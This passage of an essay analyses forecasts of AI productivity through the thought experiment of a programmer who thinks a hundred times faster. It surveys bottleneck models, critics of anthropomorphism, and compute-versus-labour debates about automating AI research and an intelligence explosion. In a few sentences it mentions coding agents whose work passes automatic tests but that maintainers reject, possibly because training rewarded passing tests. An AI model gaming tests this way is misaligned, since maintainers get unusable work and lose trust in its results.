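Reed's argument affects the programmer less than an AI in training, since the programmer is already competent when the year begins. He also treats coding as an exception, because programs are text and past programmers have left an enormous amount of it to learn from. The difficulty arises when the project requires a skill the programmer doesn't have. Someone who has never worked in a hospital could write a technically excellent system for managing wards and find out only from the nurses that it takes too long to use during an emergency.

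Reed admits that his claims are bombastic and some are partly guesses. A commenter suggested that a system might suddenly become able to generalise after enough training, and that industries where AI is easy to use could supply that training cheaply. If so, a fast learner might need much less practice in each new field than Reed expects.

### The novelty bottleneck

Some waits remain because the programmer is building something for someone else. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), Liang divides a task into E small decisions. For a share ν of these decisions, which he calls novel, the agent doing the work can't predict what the person who asked for it wants, so that person has to specify it. The person also has to check the results, correct mistakes and divide the work into suitable pieces. If each of these takes a fixed average effort per decision, then

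human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

Human effort grows in proportion to the number of decisions in a task, even with a better agent that makes fewer mistakes and needs less checking. In Liang's simulations with 30% of decisions novel, a much more capable agent reduced the human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. Specification accounts for 0.30 of the remaining 0.36.

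So the programmer's f might not fall as the project grows. Suppose a working year consists of 2,000 decisions that take an hour each, and 10% of them need fifteen minutes of a customer's time. The customer is then busy for 50 hours, so f is 2.5% and the overall speed-up is about 29. Even if the customer spends a full 2,000-hour working year answering questions, the programmer can complete at most 40 working years in that time.

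Liang calls the proportional growth of human effort "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows directly from five assumptions. His simulations put numbers on those assumptions without testing them. He also says what would happen if each one failed:

- **Decisions are roughly independent.** In practice, one instruction can settle many decisions. A customer who says "make it work like the old system" may have answered thousands of questions at once. Liang accepts that this could reduce the effort greatly, and that the effort might then grow more slowly than the task.
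- **Each decision is either novel or routine.** A real agent might guess correctly 70% of the time. Liang thinks this would soften the result, but that effort would still grow in proportion to the task as long as each decision had some chance of needing a person.
- **Someone has to inspect the results.** Automatic tests or mathematical proofs could remove most of the checking, though a test can't tell the customer what to ask for.
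- **People know what they want before the work starts.** Often they find out only when they see a first version, which means more human effort. An agent that pursued its own goals would need no instructions, but Liang leaves that case out.
- **The agent doesn't learn during the task.** If it did, it could need fewer and fewer answers as it came to understand the customer. Under one pattern of learning, the effort of specifying would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang considers this the most likely way for his model to fail.

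The last assumption doesn't hold for a human programmer. After a year of working with a customer, most programmers can guess many of the customer's answers, and a sped-up programmer could study every earlier answer before asking again. Liang's model therefore fits current AI agents, which he says don't update their underlying model during a task, better than it fits the sped-up person in the thought experiment.

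The model also doesn't limit thinking speed. Liang argues that an AI thinking a hundred times faster than a human researcher could fit a year of insights into a few days, even if each insight depended on the one before. So the bottleneck applies to decisions that somebody else has to make. Davis needed nobody's approval for the design of TempleOS, and a fast programmer working alone could also avoid this delay, though the resulting program might not appeal to anyone else.

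### A range for the year's output

The best case for the programmer is a project with a complete written specification and thorough automatic tests, such as a new compiler for an existing programming language. The programmer doesn't have to consult anyone, so an f of about 1% is plausible, and the year's output would equal around 200 working years of programming. At the average rate in Wheeler's estimate, that is a program of several hundred thousand lines.

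For software that depends on colleagues and customers, an f of 10% to 30% gives between 3 and 40 working years, depending on how many of the waits are limited to office hours. Reorganising the work could raise the total, especially where tests and equipment cause the delays. A sensible range for the whole thought experiment is therefore about 3 to 200 working years, and the upper half applies only to unusually self-contained projects.

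The unaccelerated share, f, usually affects the estimate more than the speed of thought does. When f is 10%, doubling the speed from 100 to 200 times a person's raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 to only 9.6, while halving f raises it to 16.8. The two changes help equally when f is about 1/s, or 1% for this programmer. Above that, a forecaster learns more from finding out what the programmer would have to wait for than from a better estimate of how fast the programmer thinks.

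## Where an AI differs from a sped-up person

The range of 3 to 200 working years applies to a person who thinks a hundred times faster. To use it for an AI, a forecaster has to assume that the AI resembles that person in every way that affects the work. Critics call this assumption anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something without enough evidence.

Some critics doubt the speed, some doubt that the machine should be called "human-level", and some doubt that a fast human-level mind would achieve what the forecast claims. The second objection can be correct even if the machine is a hundred times faster than a person.

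### Names that assume an ability

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called these names wishful mnemonics, because a researcher who uses them assumes an ability that still needs demonstrating. He suggested renaming the code "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding.

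His argument needs two premises: that a name adds nothing to what a program can do, and that people judge the program partly by its name. It concerns only the label, and leaves open how fast the program runs and whether it understands anything. One can apply his test to the thought experiment. "A programmer with a hundred years could write an operating system" seems plausible, but "G0034, which fixes 80% of the faults on a list a hundred times faster than a person, could write an operating system in a year" obviously needs more evidence.

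Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that AI tests cover only limited versions of the skills they are named after. When the best programs beat the human scores on tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. Programs can also pass these tests by using shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the data that lead to right answers for the wrong reasons. A person with the same score would usually have the wider skill, but a program might not.

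The programs she discusses are at least five years old, so they are a poor guide to what AI can't do now, but the inference she criticises is still easy to make. SWE-bench is named after software engineering, yet if Reed's figure for rejected solutions is right, a maintainer might use only about half of the work produced by an agent that scores 90%.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains why people make this inference. In a 2017 passage quoted in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that when people hear that a machine has performed a task, they assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same. This works for people because their abilities tend to come together. Someone who can write a payroll system can usually also explain it, and will probably notice obvious errors in its output. Brooks considers the competence of AI systems very narrow,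 so he, like Mitchell, objects to the label.

Brooks's example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) is a program that correctly labeled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do that would also know where the baby was and how to pick it up. The program could locate the baby only roughly, and he thought a grotesque collage of baby parts could fool it.

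In the later piece, Brooks makes the stronger claim that language models cannot reason at all. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two open problems in mathematics on a fixed budget, unless "reason" means reasoning as people do. A forecaster can accept his warning about narrow competence without accepting the stronger claim, because the forecast depends on what work the machine can finish.

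Brooks also argues that most successful AI systems rely on a person somewhere to smooth over their mistakes, and that companies sometimes hide this. In one chain of supermarkets without checkouts, customers walked out and received the correct bill, but each visit required an hour or more of work by remote staff watching videos. Timing only the customer's exit would have given an enormous speed-up factor. The system's total time should include the staff's work, just as an AI programmer's total should include any time people spend rescuing it.

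### Thinking as a substitute for experiment

The technology writer Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He says that nobody can find out how cells age or how particles behave without data, and that collecting the data takes calendar time. He argues that physicists who became a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. He thinks simulations only partly help. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check it against real cells, which still run at their normal speed.

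Kelly disputes the inference from speed to achievement. In terms of Amdahl's formula, he thinks the share of work that would not speed up is large in medicine and physics, though he agrees that AI would speed up discovery significantly. His argument is weaker for programming, because testing a compiler means running the compiler itself, and a faster computer speeds up that test without leaving anything out. The argument is stronger for programs that must be tested with real users or real printers.

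Kelly also objects to the label "human-level", because he denies that intelligence is a single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. This is a good reason not to call a whole mind human-level. The objection matters less when the label refers to a specific job, such as writing a compiler, since one can compare two finished compilers without ranking the minds that wrote them.

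Kelly's doubts about speed concern whole brain emulation. He points out that Church's thesis assumes unlimited time and memory, and infers that a machine made of very different material from a brain couldn't think in the same way at the same speed. He doesn't estimate how slow an emulation would be. His argument still allows a machine to reach the same result by another method, which he expects to happen often. He compares this to aircraft, which fly with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping.

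In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question a later step. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as objecting that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They compare AI to electricity. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as language models, from building products with it and from the slow spread of those products. His premises are that AI changes the world mostly through products people adopt, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product based on it will be useful.

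If they are right, the fast programmer might still finish an operating system within a year, but people might take ten years to switch to it. Their argument leaves the estimate of working years unchanged, but it is an objection to any forecast that infers economic changes from finished software. Forecasters must therefore say whether "achieve" means that the software exists or that people use it.

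*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This argument is sound but limited, because slow adoption is compatible with many accounts of what AI is, including one that likens it to a workforce of very fast programmers.

### Human motives and inhuman speed

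Yudkowsky often uses sped-up minds in his arguments, but he also warns against anthropomorphism. He gives the warning in his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), and the website for his book with Soares develops it in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works only as far as the two are alike. For example, pulp magazines used to show insect-like aliens carrying off beautiful women. The illustrators presumably found the women attractive and never asked why a giant insect would.

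Yudkowsky and Soares reject the claim that AIs will take revenge for years of unpaid work, even though it would support their own view that AI is dangerous. A machine can be highly intelligent without the feelings that make a person vengeful. This is an objection to the label "human-level" wherever it implies human motives.

Yudkowsky rejects humans as a model for an AI's motives, but he still uses speed comparisons such as *That Alien Message*. The two are consistent, because a mind can think fast whatever its motives. In his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he asks readers to visualise an alien civilisation that thinks at millions of times human speed. At a million times, a year of thought takes about 31 seconds. But a reader who pictures a civilisation also pictures scientists who specialise, argue and build instruments, and these human habits explain much of what civilisations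 achieve. The comparison therefore still relies partly on a human model for what an AI could achieve.

Removing the human words doesn't necessarily help. An annotated copy of the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2026) restates the thought experiment in mechanical language, replacing the alien civilisation with a statistical model that generates outputs much faster than people can read. This avoids anthropomorphism, but it compares the model's speed with human reading instead of human thinking. At the usual three-quarters of a word per token, a model that writes 50 tokens a second is already about nine times as fast as a person reading silently, which is far short of a million times.

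### The differences one at a time

Most of these critics think that treating an AI as a sped-up person makes forecasts too high. But some differences between an AI and a person make those forecasts too low, so it helps to consider each trait separately.

| Trait | What the analogy assumes | What AI agents had in 2025 and 2026 | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | The programmer improves with practice | No change to the underlying model during a task | Too high |
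| Memory in long projects | The programmer remembers past decisions | Separate sessions, with notes to connect them | Too high |
| Uneven abilities | Someone who codes well can do the related work | Some results beyond any expert, and some failures at simple tasks | Too high or too low, depending on the project |
| Similar mistakes across copies | Copies check one another as colleagues do | The same training, and probably many of the same blind spots | Too high for teams |
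| Breadth of knowledge | The programmer knows a few fields | Training on text from a great many fields | Too low |
| Fatigue | The programmer needs rest | No need for sleep, but sometimes worse results in long sessions | Too low, unless round-the-clock work already counts |
| Instant copying | A new colleague needs training | A new copy can start with everything the first one has read | Too low |
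| Pursuit of the assigned goal | The programmer wants what the customer means | Persistent work that may satisfy a test and not the customer | Usually too high |

**Learning on the job.** Liang says current agents don't update their underlying model while they work. The programmer who improved for ten years and then stayed level produced about 228 times the first year's output in a century. One who never improved would produce only 100 times that first-year output, so a forecaster who assumes ordinary human learning would overestimate the output of an agent that doesn't learn by a factor of about 2.3. The company could also replace the model with a better one during the year, which has no equivalent for a single programmer.

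**Memory in long projects.** Carlini's agents relied on notes from one session to the next. If an agent can take in 200,000 tokens at once and needs 150,000 tokens of code and notes to understand where the project stands, only a quarter of its capacity is left for new work, and that share shrinks as the project grows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that accuracy can also decline over long conversations. But an agent can search a whole program for every use of a function, which a person would find tedious and might do badly.

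**Uneven abilities.** The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could quite easily play draughts as well as an adult but could hardly see or move as well as a one-year-old. Mitchell uses his remark to argue that what people find hard is a poor guide to what machines find hard. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) reports that larger models got better at some difficult tasks while still failing at others that people would expect to be easy. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that no mathematician had solved.

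An average over such abilities is a poor guide to how an AI will do on a particular project. The analogy underestimates the AI if the project mostly needs its strong abilities, and may badly overestimate it if the project needs one of its weak ones. Tools can fill some of the gaps. For example, a model that is bad at adding large numbers can write a short program to add them.

A varied group can outvote one member's mistake, but copies of a language model have identical parameters, so an instruction that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Suppose a model gets 10% of its design decisions wrong, and five copies vote on each decision. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five copies share half of their mistakes, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time, and adding a thousand copies would barely lower that rate.

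Nobody has good figures for what share of an AI programmer's mistakes its copies also make. Carlini's sixteen agents all got stuck on the same bug, but it was the first thing that stopped the kernel from compiling, and sixteen different people would probably have got stuck there too. A single sped-up person also repeats their own mistakes, so shared mistakes are mainly a problem for forecasts that treat a hundred copies as a hundred different people.

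**Breadth of knowledge.** The sped-up programmer needs about eighteen days to master a subject like cryptography, so twenty subjects would take the whole year. A Linux distribution needs more than twenty specialities, including numerical linear algebra. A language model has already read a great deal about all of them and can start work at once. It may know some subjects less well than a specialist, and its knowledge comes from text, so its advantage is limited in industries that, as Reed points out, leave few written records.

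**Fatigue.** The figure of 438 working years already includes nights and weekends, so a forecaster shouldn't add more time because machines don't sleep. An agent's work can still get worse over time for reasons other than tiredness, as *Does Thinking More always Help?* found for models forced to keep reasoning. A company can deal with this by starting a new session, but the agent then loses anything that isn't in its notes.

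A new AI agent can start immediately from a copy of another agent's conversation, whereas a human team has to spend weeks explaining a project to each new member. Lin, Ye and colleagues built a system that used this kind of copying, though it was only one possible reason for the system's speed.

A human programmer would need a reason to keep pursuing an assigned goal for a hundred years, and most people would lose interest. Machines may not have this problem. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no passion for chess and no wish to be the best. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a young player who lost those feelings would probably stop improving, but Deep Blue's method didn't require them.

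The analogy also assumes that the programmer will do what the customer obviously meant. The maintainers in Reed's example rejected work that had passed every automatic test, so an agent can pass the tests without doing the job. Reed's figure doesn't show why the agents fell short. They may have misunderstood what maintainers want, or their training may have rewarded passing tests. Yudkowsky and Soares expect future systems to understand what people mean and not to care, but their prediction is about machines far more capable than the ones in these studies.

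### Denying an ability because it looks different

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that lowering every forecast in response to the critics can also be a mistake. Comparative psychologists have tested animals for more than a century, often with tasks that suit people better, and they have wrongly denied animals some abilities as well as wrongly crediting them with others.

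One example is whether dogs understand that a hidden object still exists. In the standard test, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later experiments showed that the container was distracting the dogs, and tests that avoided this distraction suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

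Language models have a similar problem with large sums. A model receives numbers as tokens rather than individual digits, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. In a sum like 100100100 + 999999, the tokens may not line up with the hundreds and thousands, so the model has to add digits in awkward groups. When researchers reduced this difficulty, the models did much better. Someone who had seen only the first results might have concluded that the models couldn't handle numbers, when part of the problem was how the numbers were split into tokens.

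Voudouris and colleagues balance this with the story of Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave unconsciously. Image-recognition programs sometimes named objects more accurately than people did, but they similarly relied mostly on textures and other superficial patterns. So their accuracy collapsed after changes to the pictures that no person could see.

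The remedy in both cases is to vary the test. Suppose an agent fails to fix a fault in a large program. Before concluding that it can't debug, an evaluator could give it the same fault in a smaller program, or let it run the code. If the agent succeeds, the evaluator could rename every function and remove any comments that hint at the answer. If the agent then fails, it was probably relying on the hints. Freire and colleagues similarly recommend separating what a system does from claims about the ability behind it, and judging each ability on its own.

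In 1989, Kasparov underestimated what computers would be able to do. When an interviewer asked him whether one would ever be world champion, he called the idea ridiculous, because he thought chess needed intuition and imagination. In the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, the computer sacrificed a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the rematch a year later.

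Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov expected a computer to play like a person with some parts missing. Deep Blue lacked the intuitive sense of a position he had in mind, but it searched so many future moves that it found many of the same good moves anyway. They compare his expectation to expecting a robot arm without blood to fail as a human arm would.

Brooks uses chess to make the opposite point. He says that chess programs have nowhere near human-level competence because they can't explain their moves or teach a student. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on the job. The limits Brooks mentions matter to a company that wants a chess teacher, but not to one that just wants to win games. Similarly, Lin argues that language models can't truly replicate human intelligence because they lack bodily experience. This may be true and still not matter if a project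 needs a correct proof and nobody minds how the machine found it.

### The analogy as a lower bound

For a whole brain emulation, the analogy is close to literal. An accurate emulation of a competent programmer would have that programmer's memory, habits, interests and ability to learn, so nearly every difference in the table would disappear. The emulation could still be copied, though, and the copies would share the programmer's mistakes. A forecaster would still need to estimate the waiting time and what a century of work is worth, but not whether "human-level" was the right description. However, no emulation exists, and Kelly suspects that one would be slow or very expensive.

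For other kinds of AI, defenders of the analogy can make the more modest claim that the sped-up person gives a lower bound on what the AI could achieve. If a system is at least as good as the programmer at everything the project needs, and a hundred times faster at all of it, it should achieve at least as much as the programmer would with a hundred times as long. Its broader knowledge and ability to copy itself can't make it do worse, because it could leave them unused. On this view, a forecaster who uses the analogy is being cautious.

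The argument is valid, but its condition is hard to meet, because "everything the project needs" includes learning from experience and remembering decisions for the whole length of the project. A system could match the programmer on every task that takes a day and still fail the condition for a task that takes ten years.

Suppose a system matches the programmer on nine of the ten skills a project needs, and each skill takes up a tenth of the working time. Suppose also that the project involves no other waiting, so the sped-up programmer would complete 438 working years in one calendar year. The lower bound then depends on the tenth skill.

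- **The system can manage without it.** Perhaps the missing skill is sketching a design on a whiteboard to explain it to colleagues, and there are no colleagues. Or perhaps the system can get the same result in some other way, as Deep Blue did. The lower bound survives.
- **A person can supply it.** Someone else then does a tenth of the work at ordinary speed, so the overall speed-up is 9.2. With one person who works office hours, the total is at most ten working years. If the company employs people to answer around the clock, it is about 40.
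- **Nobody can separate it from the rest.** Perhaps the missing skill is noticing that the customer has asked for the wrong thing. The system can't call for help, because it doesn't notice when it needs any. It could produce hundreds of working years of excellent code that nobody wants.

In the second case, the supposed lower bound is at least eleven times too high. Even if the system were a thousand times faster than a person at the other nine skills, instead of a hundred, the overall speed-up would rise only from 9.2 to 9.9.

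This can happen even if the system has some of the missing skill. Suppose the project involves fifty decisions that need the tenth skill, and any wrong decision ruins it. A programmer who gets 99% of them right has about a 61% chance of getting through all fifty, while a system that gets 90% right has about a 0.5% chance. The odds are better in real projects because people find and repair many of their mistakes, but someone has to notice a mistake first, and noticing may be part of the missing skill.

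The lower bound is therefore most useful for a job whose skills people can list and test, such as translating a program that has a complete set of tests into another programming language. For a job like building a new product for hospitals, nobody could be confident that the list was complete. Brooks points out that people handle a tornado or a sheet of styrofoam on the road by using general abilities they didn't learn from driving. A list of driving skills would leave those abilities out.

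### Other analogies

A forecaster who stops imagining an AI as a sped-up person needs another way to think about a machine nobody has seen, and the usual alternatives also rest on assumptions.

Treating AI as a tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity suggests, highlights the people who have to adopt it. But it tends to involve assuming that a person decides on each use, so that output depends on how many people use the tool and for how long. Carlini's agents chose their own tasks for two weeks. The tool analogy still partly fit, because he had to design the tests and step in when the agents got stuck, but his working hours would have been a poor guide to how much code they wrote.

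Comparing an AI to evolution avoids anthropomorphism completely, because evolution produced eyes and brains without any understanding. Bostrom relied on this comparison in his suggestion about simulating the history of life. It assumes that each trial takes little time and effort and that something reliably separates the successes from the failures. It fits an agent that tries thousands of small changes to make a program faster, because timing the program shows whether each change worked. It fits badly when a single trial means releasing a product and waiting six months. Evolution also starts with no knowledge, so the comparison greatly understates the speed of a model trained on most of the programming literature.

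Comparing an AI to a company helps because people have seen many companies of different sizes, as Bostrom remarked of groups in general. The comparison also suits an AI that runs as many copies. But a company's staff have different training and opinions, and the company hires outsiders when it lacks a skill, so picturing the copies as a company can exaggerate how well they would catch one another's mistakes. It can also understate how quickly they could share what they know. The comparison needs a parallelisation exponent instead of a speed-up factor, and the exponent's value is very uncertain.

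## From one programmer to a research laboratory

Many forecasters apply the thought experiment to a whole AI company. They imagine replacing its researchers with many fast AI researchers, and ask how much faster the company would find algorithms that get the same performance from less computing power. The company would still have to test its ideas by training models, and speeding up its researchers wouldn't give it more chips for this.

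### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) suggests estimating the effect by comparing three companies. NormalCorp is an ordinary AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has much less time and fewer staff, and AutomatedCorp has much more of both.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
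| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median at a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the world's best | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

An H100-year is the work that one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year. All three companies have the same total number of H100-years, so any difference in progress should come from the staff. AutomatedCorp represents a real company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work fifty times faster than a person, and so do fifty years of work in one year. The real company's chips are no faster, so the reader has to ignore the fact that a company with fifty years could run a single experiment for five of them.

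Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of work. Having so much less time, staff and talent therefore reduces SlowCorp's progress by at least a factor of ten. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, with an even larger difference in staff, so he infers that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least about ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty times.

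The guess of a twentyfold gain is far lower than simple multiplication would suggest. AutomatedCorp does 2,500 times as much thinking as NormalCorp. Even if losses from dividing the work make its fifty times larger staff worth only about three times as much, its effective labour is about 160 times greater. If that labour produces only a twentyfold gain, each doubling of labour makes progress only about one and a half times as fast, so the guess already allows for a considerable shortage of computing power.

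### Reversing the experiment

Forecasters can check a claim about the effect of a speed-up by imagining an equal slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks that researchers who worked fifty times faster would only double the rate of progress, because experiments take up most of the time. Would researchers who worked fifty times slower only halve it? If not, the forecaster needs to explain why speed matters so much more below the human level than above it.

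The check also applies to optimistic claims. Someone who expects that speeding up researchers fifty times would speed up progress fifty times should ask whether slowing them down fifty times would cut progress to a fiftieth. It might not cut progress that much, because slowed researchers with the same total computing power could still leave large automatic searches running while they thought.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a short version of the same argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, which makes it easier to believe that a much larger or faster workforce would speed it up.

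But a forecaster can, with good reason and without inconsistency, expect different effects in the two directions. If the programmer whose job is 30% waiting thinks a hundred times faster, the job goes only 3.3 times as fast, by Amdahl's formula. If the programmer thinks a hundred times slower, the job takes 70 times as long, because thinking now takes up nearly all of the time.

Greenblatt responds by imagining aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and whose researchers are all about as good as our median ones. These aliens have as much computing power as we do. They could use the same arguments that people use to doubt that faster researchers would help them, but they would be underestimating the gain from reaching our speed. He thinks that unless we know something about our own position that rules out the same mistake, we should expect a comparable speed-up from our level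 to have a similar effect.

The aliens could still learn a lot by keeping time records. If the programmer thought a hundred times more slowly, waiting would take up only 0.4% of the job instead of 30%, so speed would obviously help. Greenblatt accepts that experiments on how research responds to more or less labour could show a real difference between the two steps, but he doubts that anyone could establish one just by reasoning about how AI research works.

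### Reasons the two steps might differ

Greenblatt and Lifland adjusted the staff numbers because large groups lose more by dividing their work. SlowCorp has a fifth as many people as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many. These two differences have about the same effect if the parallelisation exponent is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, since 5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2. Nobody has measured these exponents, but using a lower one for larger groups is more cautious than using one value throughout.

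A week may also be unfairly short for human research, since people could spend much of it getting started. To compensate, Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computing power. Fifty years could have similar advantages over one year, but he still expects going from a year to a week to do more damage than going from fifty years to a year.

The change in talent is also uneven. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp brings everyone up to their level. If a few exceptional people make most of the important decisions, losing them could hurt SlowCorp more than having 200,000 of them would help AutomatedCorp.

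Another possible difference is that companies choose how much to spend on staff and chips. If NormalCorp has found roughly the best balance, both of the other companies are far from it. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a hundred times less water would ruin the crop but a hundred times more would hardly improve it. He doubts that this matters much for AI. The computing power used in research had grown more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years or so before he wrote, so he thinks it unlikely that staff and computing are both useful only within a narrow range. Companies also can't get much faster employees by paying more, so nobody chose the current speed of researchers.

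A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the field had years to adjust to that growth, whereas SlowCorp gets none. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and probably wouldn't know what to do with them. It couldn't train a large model in the usual way, because that takes more than a week. Companies that had always worked under these conditions would have found ways to train models in a day and would have automated far more of their experiments.

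SlowCorp would therefore lose less if it had been organised for its own ratio of staff to computing, and that smaller loss is the right one to reverse. AutomatedCorp has a similar problem, but its staff have plenty of time to develop new methods. The commenter could not guess how well the adapted SlowCorp would do. This seems a good objection to the figure of ten, which comes from imagining the company as if it appeared today, but it doesn't show that the true loss is small.

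Another reader kept thinking about practical limits on SlowCorp's chips, such as the time they need to exchange data, even though the authors had asked readers to ignore them. So part of the loss people imagine may come from these limits rather than from slow researchers.

A third commenter thought tenfold was more likely than twentyfold, because a thousand research groups might all find the same twenty insights. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable. With an exponent of 0.4, having fifty times as many researchers would help only as much as making the original staff about five times faster. The AIs are fifty times faster, so the estimate depends more on their speed than on their number.

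### Computing as a second input

How much the extra thinking helps depends on whether it can replace computing power. Labour and computing power are substitutes if a laboratory with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. For example, researchers with more time could choose their experiments more carefully, or learn what they need from smaller ones. Labour and computing power are complements if more of one helps little without more of the other, as when researchers have more good ideas than they can test.

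Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research effort, with equal weight on computing K and labour L, is

effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K times L. The table shows what happens if labour increases while computing stays the same.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
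|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 7 times | About 300 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, there is a limit to what extra labour can achieve, but it can be very high if σ is only slightly below 1. So showing that labour and computing are complements doesn't show that the limit is low. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI made a similar point. It warned that if labour and computing are complements, faster software progress could last only until computing ran short, and that how long this would take depends on a number it knew of no good estimate for.

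Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what four AI companies did between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, they could presumably substitute computing for labor. Their estimate was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a model in which researchers learn only from experiments close in size to the company's largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computing got cheaper. Their estimate for σ was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So with equal weights, a hundred times as much labour could increase research effort 35-fold or not at all, depending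 on which model is right.

There were only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of the data were rough. The companies don't regularly publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training. This assumption is especially a problem for the second model, because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Calculating the price of computing differently also lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.

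*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. One could also ask them how much less progress they would make with half the staff, as a reversal test for people who know the work.

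### Whether small experiments are enough

The two models make different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. This was also the main dispute in the comments on the three companies. One commenter argued that the ten-million-fold growth in computing was irrelevant because AI models had grown too, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run had not increased nearly as much. He doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, because models that small aren't capable enough to show whether the method works.

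Another commenter pointed out that many ideas improve small models but fail on large ones, so companies test new methods in conditions close to the real ones. He guessed, without inside knowledge, that the final tests use at least a hundredth of the computing power of the eventual training run.

The reply was that some methods carry over to larger models. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was developed when models were much smaller. If only near-frontier experiments were informative, past progress would be nearly useless for the much larger models of the future, which seems too strong a conclusion. The commenter agreed that past gains are still useful but expected each new one to need more resources.

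AutomatedCorp could also choose to train a smaller model. If its largest training run used about a thousandth of the computing, the company could run many experiments near that size. According to the reply's estimate, this would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which the company would make up in less than three months at twenty times the normal speed. The first commenter accepted that this could work, so a person can believe that small experiments teach little about large models without concluding that extra researchers would be useless. The strategy would fail if the smaller model couldn't do what the company needed, or if the gains at that size quickly ran out.

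### Returns to research effort

The twentyfold estimate covers only the first jump in speed. Better algorithms would then give the company more or better AI researchers, who could improve the algorithms further. If each round of improvement came faster than the one before, there would be an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less. Greenblatt thinks that if the initial jump is greater than twentyfold, AI would probably make at least three years of progress, at the ordinary pace, in the following year, even with diminishing returns.

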